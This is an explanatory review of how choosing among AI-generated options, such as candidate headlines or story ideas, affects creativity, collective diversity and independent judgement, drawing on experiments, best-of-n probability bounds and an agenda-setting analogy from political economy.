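# Choosing among AI-generated options: effects on creativity, diversity and independent judgement

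## What does it mean to choose among AI-generated options?

In a generate-and-select workflow, an AI system produces candidates and a person chooses among them. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can generate another headline, story idea or product description at almost no cost. Researchers study the quality of the resulting work, how much different people's work still differs, and whether the person choosing still exercises independent judgement.

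An editor needs a headline for a story about a city council that has voted to put off closing a library until spring. If the headline field is blank, she has to decide what the news is and then find words for it. If a language model gives her three options, "Council saves Elm Street library", "Elm Street library saved after protests" and "Reprieve for Elm Street readers", she only has to pick one. All three treat the vote as good news for the library, and the first two are wrong because the council has only postponed the closure. She can compare the headlines with each other and with the story, but nothing on the screen prompts her to ask whether the headline should be about the budget instead. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on much the same contrast.

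### From approving to writing alone

Picking from three lines is one of several ways to share the work. Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers on text-generation systems and sorted the human part into five kinds: guiding the model, selecting or rating its output, post-editing, interactive editing, and writing with the model's assistance. Ding and colleagues then placed selection, guidance and post-editing on a line that runs from no human control to full human control. With approval of a single output near the bottom and unaided writing at the top, the scale for the headline looks like this:

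| Way of working | What the editor does | Source of the final words |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Accepts or rejects one headline | The model |
| Selecting | Picks one of several headlines, unchanged | The model |
| Guiding, then selecting | Chooses keywords such as "delay" or "budget", then picks among headlines that use them | The model, on the editor's theme |
| Post-editing | Corrects or rewrites a finished headline | The model's draft, with the editor's changes |
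| Writing with suggestions | Starts the headline herself and takes or ignores proposed continuations | Mostly the editor |
| Writing alone | Starts from the blank line | The editor |

Interactive editing, in which the model redrafts after each human change, falls between post-editing and writing with suggestions.

The scale ranks control over the final words, and control over the idea follows a slightly different order. An editor who chooses the keyword "delay" has decided the point of the headline without typing any of it, while a post-editor can change every word and still leave the rescue as the point. The taxonomy of Cheng and colleagues reflects this difference, because the person starts the process when guiding the model, and the model starts it when the person selects or post-edits. Review, meaning comment without rewriting, belongs near the bottom of the scale because a comment changes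 the text only if the next reviser acts on it.

Headlines are also an easy case. In *Advancing GUI for Generative AI*, Ding (2024) classes writing them as a fixed-scope task because the article already limits what the headline can say. He distinguishes this from small creative tasks, such as inventing analogies, and from long, interdependent ones, such as exploring a dataset. He proposes more human involvement as tasks become more creative and complex. Findings about choosing headlines may therefore not apply well to choosing plots.

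### Creativity

Researchers usually measure creativity by asking people who took no part in the work to rate it. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which treats creativity as one overall judgement rather than a sum of separate marks. Four raters scored each story from 1 to 7 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) instead multiply a rating of whether the work is usable by a rating of how creative it is, so an unusable idea scores zero even if it is rated highly creative.

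Whether AI-generated ideas are judged "more creative" than human ones can depend on whether judges are asked about purchase intent or novelty. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked consumers about product ideas from MBA students and from GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Average purchase intent was 46% for the ideas GPT-4 produced without being given examples, and 40% for the students' ideas. The students' ideas scored higher on novelty, at 41% compared with 37% for GPT-4's.

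Someone who sees only one AI-generated work also cannot tell how similar it is to others generated from the same prompt, and so might find it fresh. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and collected 100 continuations. In Kafka's text, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of the 100 continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, in another 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

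### Collective diversity

Collective diversity is the property that such a reader misses: how different the outputs of many people on the same task are from one another. The usual measure relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows serves as their similarity, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For *n* texts with pairwise similarities *s*, diversity is one minus the mean over all pairs:

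$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate the idea with three products for students: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser, and a strap that ties a water bottle to a backpack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the book holder and the riser have a similarity of 0.8, and that each has a similarity of 0.2 to the strap. The mean similarity is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4, so diversity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the strap is replaced with a tablet stand whose similarity to both other products is 0.8, diversity drops to 0.2, even though the tablet stand may well be the better product.

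In the study's data, the students' ideas had a diversity of about 0.78 and GPT-4's about 0.59. These values depend on the embedding model, so they are much better for comparisons within a study than between studies. They also don't measure novelty, which compares one idea with what already exists. For example, three stale ideas about unrelated problems would still form a diverse set.

The measure's weakness is that embeddings respond to wording as well as content. Xu and colleagues asked four people whether pairs of plot segments shared the same development, and compared their answers with several automatic measures. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.50 with the human answers, compared with 0.85 for asking GPT-4 directly whether the plot element recurred. The test used only 20 pairs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the Kafka continuations show the problem clearly.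 "Take a left at the bakery" and "pass the old library, then left" are the same event in different words. Li and colleagues likewise note that paraphrase can raise the measured diversity of their own stories without changing the narrative.

This error can go in either direction. Paraphrase makes near-identical plots look more varied than they are, so claims to have restored diversity may be mistaken. But human writers also vary more in style, which could exaggerate the gap between people and models. To check for this, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 of their ideas. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so most of it, at least for product ideas, comes from what the ideas are about.

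*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) measures diversity with a suite of metrics chosen in advance, on the grounds that no single metric captures it. The suite includes overlap of word sequences and a byte-level embedding that may register style. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) replaces the distance score with a judgement of which of two stories is closer to a third in narrative, which human readers can also make.

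### Independent judgement

Independent judgement is what a person would have concluded without seeing the AI's output. Nobody can observe this judgement in someone who has already seen the output, so experimenters approximate it. Some ask participants for an answer, show them the AI's answer and then ask again. Others compare people who saw the output with people who did not.

When the answer is a number, researchers can use the ask-twice design to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. If the editor expects 10,000 readers, the system forecasts 20,000 and she settles on 14,000, the weight is 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4. A high weight is not necessarily bad. If the story then drew 19,000 readers, a higher weight would have made her final answer more accurate, so researchers need to record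 accuracy as well as the weight.

Choosing a headline produces no such number. The nearest equivalent is to have the editor write down what the news is before she sees the options, but committing herself first changes her state of mind when she reads them. Her agreement with an AI-generated headline says little about whether it influenced her, because she might have written "Reprieve for Elm Street readers" unprompted.

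### Anchoring, automation bias and design fixation

Three names for the influence of a seen output recur in this literature, and writers often use them loosely. The library headline separates them.

*Anchoring* is the influence of a value or example seen first on a later judgement or product. For example, after reading "saves", the editor writes "spares" and thinks it restrained, although she would have written "delays" if she had started from a blank line.

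*Automation bias* means following an automated suggestion without checking it enough, and so missing its errors or ignoring evidence one already has. For example, an editor shows automation bias if she picks the AI-suggested headline "Council saves Elm Street library" although she has just read that the closure has only been delayed.

*Design fixation* means repeating features of an example you have seen when asked for something new. Her boss wants a completely different angle, and she offers "Councillors rescue a neighbourhood's reading room". The words are new, but the council still comes to the rescue, as it did in the example on the screen.

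Automation bias can be seen only when the suggestion is wrong, because careless and careful people may both choose an accurate headline. Fixation applies only when people are asked for something new. An editor who is asked to polish a model's draft and keeps its structure is doing her job. Anchoring can happen without an error or a request for novelty, even to someone who checks every fact. Li and colleagues describe people who wrote from an AI's plan as anchored. That word fits, but "fixated" would not, because the instructions told those writers to build on the plan.

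### Where narrowing can enter

Homogenisation, a fall in collective diversity, can begin with the candidate set. If every editor's model produces only headlines about the rescue, no editor can choose one about the budget. Using a different company's model may not help much: Xu and colleagues found that plot elements in stories by Meta's LLaMA-3 recurred in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in LLaMA-3's own. Results for product ideas are more promising. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled the output of four vendors' models and measured a diversity of 0.763, compared with 0.773 for the students. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also suggests that homogenisation may come more from giving everyone the same system than from AI itself.

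Seeing the candidates can also narrow what a person writes, even if she selects none of them. The editor may reject all three headlines and write her own, but still write about a rescue because they influenced her. A log of her clicks would make her headline look completely independent.

The choice itself can also reduce diversity. Suppose 100 editors each choose from the same three headlines, and any two headlines count as either identical or different. Nguyen and colleagues note that collective diversity then becomes the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two random draws differ. If the editors split evenly, the index is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. If 80 choose the same headline and 10 choose each of the others, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. Shared taste nearly halves the diversity, even though the candidates are the same and no individual editor is biased.

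### Better for each, more alike for all

An editor judges an AI-generated headline against the one she would otherwise have written. She does not see what other editors accept, so her headline can improve while headlines across the trade become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this combination among short-story writers. Judges rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but those stories were also more like one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from a practice that makes the stories less varied overall.

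Nguyen and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let a fraction *x* of people use the same AI system. Average quality is a weighted mean of the quality of unaided work and assisted work, so it changes along a straight line as *x* grows. Diversity depends on pairs. Two people drawn at random both work unaided with probability (1 − *x*)², both use the system with probability *x*², and otherwise form a mixed pair:

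$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{unaided}} + x^2 D_{\text{assisted}} + 2x(1-x)\,D_{\text{mixed}}$$

Suppose diversity is the average difference between two works, and that this difference is 0.6 when both are unaided, 0.2 when both are assisted and 0.6 when only one is assisted. Suppose also that assistance raises quality from 0.5 to 0.7. If a tenth of people adopt the system, average quality rises to 0.52 and diversity barely falls, to 0.596. At half adoption the figures are 0.60 and 0.50, and at full adoption they are 0.70 and 0.20. Most of the loss in diversity comes after half of people have adopted the system, as pairs of assisted works become more common. Early adopters could even increase diversity if their work differed enough from everyone else's. If the difference for mixed pairs were 0.7, diversity at one-tenth adoption would be 0.61.

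The straight line for quality depends on the assumption that the value of one person's output is unaffected by how many others resemble it. That may not be true of creative work, since the fiftieth rescue headline of the day is probably worth less than the first.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) presents three earlier findings as a single paradox: essays by GPT-4 added less to collective diversity than essays by people, writers who received AI ideas produced more similar stories, and ideas that people developed with ChatGPT clustered together. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of picking from a finished set. No person chose among the GPT-4 essays, and the story writers still had to write their own stories.

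## How far can a chooser depart from what the model proposes?

An editor who only picks among a model's headlines can publish only what the model has produced. This restriction is severe when there are only a handful of candidates, even though a language model can in principle produce almost any headline. How severe it is can be calculated with elementary probability.

Write *p* for the model's distribution, which gives each possible headline the probability that the model produces it from a given prompt. The editor sees *n* headlines, each an independent draw from *p*, and picks one by any rule she likes. She can publish a particular headline *y* only if it is among the *n*. The chance that every draw misses it is (1 − *p*(*y*))ⁿ, so if *q*(*y*) is the probability that she publishes it,

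$$q(y) \le 1-(1-p(y))^n \le n\,p(y)$$

The limit holds for any chooser, because its derivation doesn't depend on her taste. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, use the same n-times bound for every selection rule, including rules that involve chance.

The same reasoning applies to a whole class of headlines. Suppose the model writes about the budget once in 1,000 draws. An editor who sees four candidates, and takes a budget headline whenever there is one, publishes one 0.4% of the time. If she would have written a budget headline herself for 30% of such stories, she would need 357 candidates per story to match that rate. Block and Polyanskiy study the general problem of how many draws someone needs to imitate a target distribution by selection alone. With rejection sampling, the classic method, the number of draws needed is roughly proportional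 to the largest ratio between the target's probabilities and the source's (here 300). They show that no other rule does much better in the worst case.

The cap of *n* times *p* holds even if the candidates are not independent of one another, because the chance that a headline appears somewhere in the set can never exceed the sum of its chances in each position. The cap can fail if *p* changes from one position to the next. When a person asks a chatbot for four headlines in one reply, the model writes the fourth with the first three in its context and may avoid similar ones. If the chance of a budget headline were 0.1% in the first position and then 0.3%, 0.6% and 1%, the cap would be 2%, five times the 0.4% cap for four separate requests.

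### The best of *n*

The n-times bound applies to one headline or one class of headlines. Researchers measure how far selection moves the whole distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(*q*/*p*) over the headlines the editor publishes. It is zero if choosing doesn't change the distribution, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the editor gives every headline a score, with no ties, and picks the highest. Rank everything the model could produce by that score and let *u* be a headline's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw, every value of *u* is equally likely. For the best of *n* draws, the density is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the ratio *q*/*p*. With four candidates, the very best headlines become four times as likely as before, a middling one becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and the worst almost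 disappear. The average of log *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, which gives

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, which means a typical published headline is about 1.9 times as likely as it would be if the editor took the model's first suggestion.

| Candidates | Most a 1-in-1,000 idea can reach | Divergence, best of *n* | Chance that the pick beats a fresh draw |
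|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.19 nats | 67% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.40 nats | 91% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.62 nats | 99% |

The last column is *n*/(*n* + 1). If an editor picks the best of four headlines and the model then produces a fifth, each of the five is equally likely to be the best, so the editor's pick is still the best four times in five. Divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, so once the set is large, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many candidates.

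Engineers use the same procedure with an automatic score in place of the editor, and many papers quoted the divergence formula as exact for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many draws the chooser sees, she can at best get the better output every time, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when the model is unlikely to produce the same thing twice. That is often true of exact wording, but ideas often repeat, as with the Kafka continuations. An editor who chooses among ideas may therefore move the distribution less than the table suggests.

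### Selection can widen variety or narrow it

Suppose 90% of the headlines the model produces are about the rescue (type A) and 10% are about the delay (type B). Each editor sees four fresh draws. At least one is type B with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, and all four are type B with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. These two probabilities determine what different groups of editors publish. Diversity in this table is again the Gini–Simpson index.

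| Who chooses | Share of type B | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model's first draw) | 10% | 0.18 |
| Editors who always prefer B | 34% | 0.45 |
| Editors who always prefer A | 0.01% | 0.0002 |
| Half prefer A, half prefer B | 17% | 0.28 |

Editors who all prefer the type of headline the model usually proposes eliminate nearly all the variety. A mixed group raises it by more than half. Editors who all prefer B end with the most varied headlines, despite agreeing completely, because two times in three all four candidates are of type A and they have to take one. With 22 candidates each, they would find a B 90% of the time, and diversity would fall back to the model's own level. The mixed group, given the same 22, would approach an even split and a diversity of 0.5. Shared taste therefore reduces diversity when editors have enough candidates, but with only four, a shared preference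 for the rarer type increases it.

Only evidence about real editors can show which of these rows they resemble. A newsroom that teaches everyone the same house style, or ranks everyone's headlines by clicks, pushes its editors towards one taste. If readers click on headlines about rescues, ranking by clicks pushes editors towards the shared taste in the third row.

### Four similar candidates are worth less than two different ones

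Selection also raises quality, though similarity among the candidates reduces this gain too. If headline quality is normally distributed and the editor can always tell which headline is best, the best of four independent candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a single draw.

If the qualities of the four headlines have a correlation of 0.8, each headline's quality can be treated as the sum of a part that all four share and a part of its own. The shared part might be the rescue framing, which makes all four better or worse depending on whether the council has dropped the closure or only postponed it. Choosing among the headlines cannot change the shared part. Each headline's own part has a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.8) = 0.45, so the expected gain is 0.45 × 1.03 = 0.46, less than the 0.56 expected from two independent candidates. To expect a gain of 1.03 from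 candidates this correlated, the editor would have to read nearly 60.

These are best cases, since real editors do not always recognise the best headline. The correlation also measures similarity in quality, not wording. Two headlines can share almost every word and differ greatly in quality if one contains an error, so a measured text similarity of 0.8 does not imply a loss of this size.

### How alike are the outputs of current models?

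The largest attempt to measure this is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had put to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. In 79% of the cases they tabulate, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, which is a diversity of less than 0.2 on the measure used so far. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. Models from two unrelated companies, DeepSeek and OpenAI, both described a set of phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

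When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much of this shows a lack of ideas. Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues compare their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. (The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes this figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.) Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor,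 and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. So a set of answers that all expressed different ideas would have a diversity of about 0.3 on this scale, and the gap to explain is between 0.2 and 0.3, much smaller than it first looks.

Still, only 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, compared with 61% of the ordinary same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted metaphors for time by content, without embeddings, they found fewer weavers than the original plot suggested but a great many rivers. In 750 answers from fifteen newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river. Among answers that used a single metaphor, the share was 85%. Four random draws from those single-metaphor answers would all be rivers about 52% of the time, leaving the chooser no way to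 avoid one. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so answers to other requests should vary more.

Neither study shows whether people would do any better, because neither has a human comparison group. People might also choose the river, which is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and left them out. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and models and found the models' answers much more alike, even after allowing for differences in layout. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites several studies in which model answers scored as high as human ones for creativity, or higher, but varied much less. Such tests use tasks like listing unusual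 uses for an object, so the results apply more to brainstorming than to headlines.

For an editor, models' agreement about what matters in a story may be more important than their agreement about metaphors. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports which questions thirteen models' summaries could still answer as the summaries got shorter. Models from different families kept much the same information, and what they kept correlated only weakly with human ratings of which questions were important. If the same holds for headlines, an editor who adds a second company's model may get new wording for the same view of the news.

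### Why the outputs converge

The most discussed explanation concerns the last stage of training. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally adjusts it towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to favour text that feels familiar, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias, and the adjustment passes this bias on to the model. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that diversity survived the imitation stage and fell during the preference stage. After the preference stage, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA drew answers that all had the same meaning. That figure needs some care because TruthfulQA asks factual questions, and answers to many of those should agree.

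The mathematics of preference training shows how a slight preference can become a strong concentration. As Beirami and colleagues set out, many of the methods in use aim at the same solution:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the reward, a score that stands in for the raters' approval, and *β* sets how strongly the training penalises departures from the old model. Suppose the old model produced a rescue 60% of the time and a delay 40%. To reach the 90–10 split of the earlier example, the odds of a rescue must rise sixfold, which requires the reward for a rescue to exceed the reward for a delay by 1.8*β*. If *β* is 0.1, that difference is only 0.18, so a mild preference among the raters is enough for the editor to see nine rescues in ten.

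The difference in reward may not reflect a real difference in quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and found that people often disagreed about which of two was better. Automatic scoring models followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If a scoring model gives two equally good answers different rewards, the lower-scored one will become rare, because an answer's probability depends exponentially on its reward. If developers then retrain a model on the candidates its users picked, those choices act as another round of preference training, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows in theory. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, show that repeated rounds with no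 outside data amplify whatever had an initial advantage.

Preference training alone is a better explanation for why one model repeats itself than for why competing models agree. To explain the agreement, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* points to overlapping web data, similar architectures and training objectives, and similar final tuning. Jiang and colleagues add that models may have learned from one another's output, but do not settle on a cause because companies keep training details private.

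Some concentration may come from learning itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested small models trained on samples of an artificial language whose true variety was known. Most of the models came out less varied than the language, although those with the least training data could come out more varied. Estimation error is one reason for the lost variety. If two words are equally common, two random draws match half the time. If a model estimates the split as 60–40 or 40–60, they match 52% of the time, so an error in either direction reduces variety. This effect does not depend on raters' tastes, so even a model without preference training could be somewhat narrower than its sources. Whether the effect matters at the scale of commercial models is unclear.

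### The power to propose

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed a political version of the editor's problem, a referendum in which a public body proposes a budget and voters can only say yes or no. They call this body the agenda setter and assume that it wants to spend as much as possible. If the voters refuse, a fallback already set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

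One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In a version with invented numbers, three voters would ideally spend 3, 5 and 8 million on the new bridge. Each values it at 10 points, less one point for every million above or below their ideal. All three value the old bridge at 4 points because it is falling apart, so they will accept at most 9, 11 and 14 million for a new one. The department needs two votes out of three, so it proposes 11 million and wins. If rival proposals could compete, the outcome would be 5 million, the middle voter's ideal. All three voters would prefer a bridge for 8 million to the one for 11 million, but the department did not put that option on the ballot.

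Now suppose the old bridge is sound and worth 8 points. The most each voter will accept drops to 5, 7 and 10 million, and the department can get only 7. That is 4 million less than before, although what voters want from a new bridge hasn't changed. In general, the worse the fallback, the more the setter can extract. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a rule under which budgets revert to zero, which reformers had favoured as a way to cut spending, may increase it.

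The comparison with generate-and-select work holds best for the fallback. If the editor rejects every candidate, she has to write the headline herself. Suppose her own headline would be worth 8 points out of 10, minus the effort of writing it. With ten minutes to deadline, the effort takes off 4 points, so she will accept any candidate worth more than 4. With a free afternoon it takes off only 1 point, so a candidate has to be worth more than 7, even though the model and her taste are the same. A publisher that cuts the time for each story, or lets its editors get out of practice, widens the range of AI-generated headlines they will accept. Offering more options is also not the same as competition. If a department put bridges for 9, 10 and 11 million on the ballot, voters would still end up spending far more than any of them wanted.

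The comparison fails because a language model does not have the highway department's motive. The department knows the voters' limits and aims for the edge of what they will tolerate. A language model samples from a distribution that preference training has pulled towards what raters like, so a typical candidate may be comfortably acceptable but ordinary. The setter's logic would apply more fully to a company that configures the system for its own ends, such as an advertising platform that earns money from clicks and ranks the candidates accordingly.

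Romer and Rosenthal also assume that voters know exactly what they want before they see the proposal. An editor often works out what the story is about while she reads the options, and if the options shape her view, their model understates the proposer's influence. It overstates that influence in another respect, because it doesn't let voters amend the proposal, as an editor usually can.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a series of votes rather than a single one. An agenda setter makes one proposal after another, and each one that passes becomes the new fallback. Under fairly general conditions, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters anticipate later proposals. Editors who repeatedly accept a draft and ask for a better one follow a procedure with the same structure. This is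 a reason for caution if the system producing the drafts has a stake in the result, but not if it has none.

### Getting outside the set

All the limits so far assume that *p* stays fixed and that the editor publishes one of the candidates unchanged. Both assumptions still hold when the editor generates more candidates. Ten rounds of four produce 40 candidates, which gives a 3.9% chance that the once-in-1,000 budget headline appears among them.

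Changing the prompt is different because it replaces *p*. If the editor asks for a headline about the budget and 60% of draws follow that request, a set of four has a 97% chance of containing at least one, though she has to think of the budget first. General requests for originality have less effect. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, they made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

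Choosers who can edit are not limited to what the model proposes. Changing "Council saves Elm Street library" to "Council delays Elm Street library closure" may produce a line that the model would hardly ever write. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if everyone copies the AI's output, the group's work is only as diverse as the AI's. In their experiments, groups whose members wrote the final text themselves, and could ask the AI for new ideas while writing, kept much more of their variety than groups that copied.

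Rejecting the whole set has a large effect even when it is rare. Suppose the editor who would write about the budget 30% of the time if left alone rejects all four candidates for one story in five and writes her own headline. For the other stories, she picks a budget headline whenever she sees one, which happens 0.4% of the time. Rejection contributes 0.2 × 30% = 6% and selection contributes 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.3%, so nearly all of her budget headlines are ones she wrote herself. If deadlines cut her rejections to one story in fifty, her budget headlines fall from about 6% to 1%, even though she sees the same candidates and has the same taste.

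## Do AI-supplied ideas make different people's work more alike?

An editor who rejects all four candidate headlines and writes her own has still read them. If they make her more likely to write about the rescue, her own headline restores less variety than the last calculation assumed. Researchers measure this influence by showing AI-generated ideas to some people but not others, then comparing what the two groups produce. In most of these experiments, people who had AI help produced more similar work. One large experiment found the opposite, probably because its comparison group saw other people's ideas instead of starting from nothing.

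### Stories written from an AI idea

Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the UK through Prolific, a site where researchers hire study participants. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. By random assignment, 95 worked alone, 100 could click a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could ask for up to five. The writers could not change the prompt or paste an idea into their story. Most people in both AI groups asked for at least one idea (82 of the 100 and 93 of the 98). Those who could have five ideas asked for 2.55 on average.

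Another 600 people then rated about six stories each on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had received AI ideas. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score averages ratings of how well it suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so.

| Change compared with writers who worked alone | One idea on offer | Up to five on offer |
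|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0–100 scale) | +4.3 | +4.1 |

The gains were modest in absolute terms. Five AI ideas raised the average novelty rating from about 3.8 to 4.1 out of 9, still below the middle of the scale. The writers' own ratings of their stories did not differ between the groups.

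The gains went mostly to the less creative writers. Before the task, everyone took a short test of inherent creativity, which involved listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5% and ratings of how well written the story was by up to 26.6%. Their stories were then rated as highly as those of the high scorers, who got good ratings with or without AI. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas made the best stories better than what creative people wrote alone.

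Each similarity figure measures how close a story is to the average of all the other stories in its group. In a large group, this number is roughly the square root of the mean pairwise similarity, so a rise of 0.87 points corresponds to a rise of at most about 1.7 points in the pairwise measure. A rise this small can still matter, because embeddings of stories on the same topic are already close together. Stories by writers who worked alone scored 83 when Doshi and Hauser compared them with a random AI idea on the same topic.

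Doshi and Hauser therefore compared the rise with the range of scores among the unaided stories, which was 8.1 points. For writers offered one idea, the rise was 10.7% of that range. But a range depends only on the two most extreme stories. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, 95 stories would span about five standard deviations, so the rise would be about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

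Offering writers five AI ideas instead of one led to a larger gain in usefulness and about the same loss of variety. All the ideas on a topic came from the same prompt to the same model, so writers with five ideas had more to choose from but were still drawing on one distribution, which may explain both results. Doshi and Hauser may also have underestimated the AI ideas' influence on this group. They compared each story only with the first idea its writer received, so a story based on the third idea would look more independent than it was.

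If similarity among the AI ideas causes the similarity among the stories, more varied ideas should reduce it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* tests this by repeating the core of the experiment with one change. The plot ideas came from prompts built around different personas instead of a single uniform prompt. As the title indicates, this can make the stories less alike, which is good evidence that the particular ideas people see affect how similar their work becomes.

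### When people write their own prompts

Doshi and Hauser's writers could not control the prompt, so people who can ask for whatever they like might get more varied help. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, using data that Lee and Chung had published a year earlier. In their experiments, Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, search the web or rely on their own imagination. Each person submitted one idea for a present, a new use for a household item or a toy made from everyday objects.

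Judges rated individual ideas from ChatGPT users as more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations depending on the experiment. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the original code on the original data and reproduced the main results.

Meincke and colleagues found much more repetition when they compared all the ideas together. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary by the Mack Institute, where Meincke and Terwiesch work, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others in concept. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people who worked without ChatGPT was unique.

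The share of unique ideas falls as a pool grows. If everyone drew at random from 50 equally likely concepts, 83% of the ideas in a group of ten would be unique, but only 14% in a group of a hundred. The 94% figure can therefore be interpreted only alongside the number of participants, and is best compared with the result for people who did the same task without ChatGPT. The shared name is stronger evidence of a common source, because nine people are very unlikely to invent the same four-word name independently.

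Across five experiments, the drop in diversity was statistically significant in 37 of 45 comparisons. With only five experiments, many of the comparisons must reuse the same ideas with a different measure or comparison group, so the 37 significant results are not separate confirmations. One experiment showed no clear drop. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*, an article from their business school, the researchers suggest that the task may have been so constrained that the answers had little room to vary in any condition.

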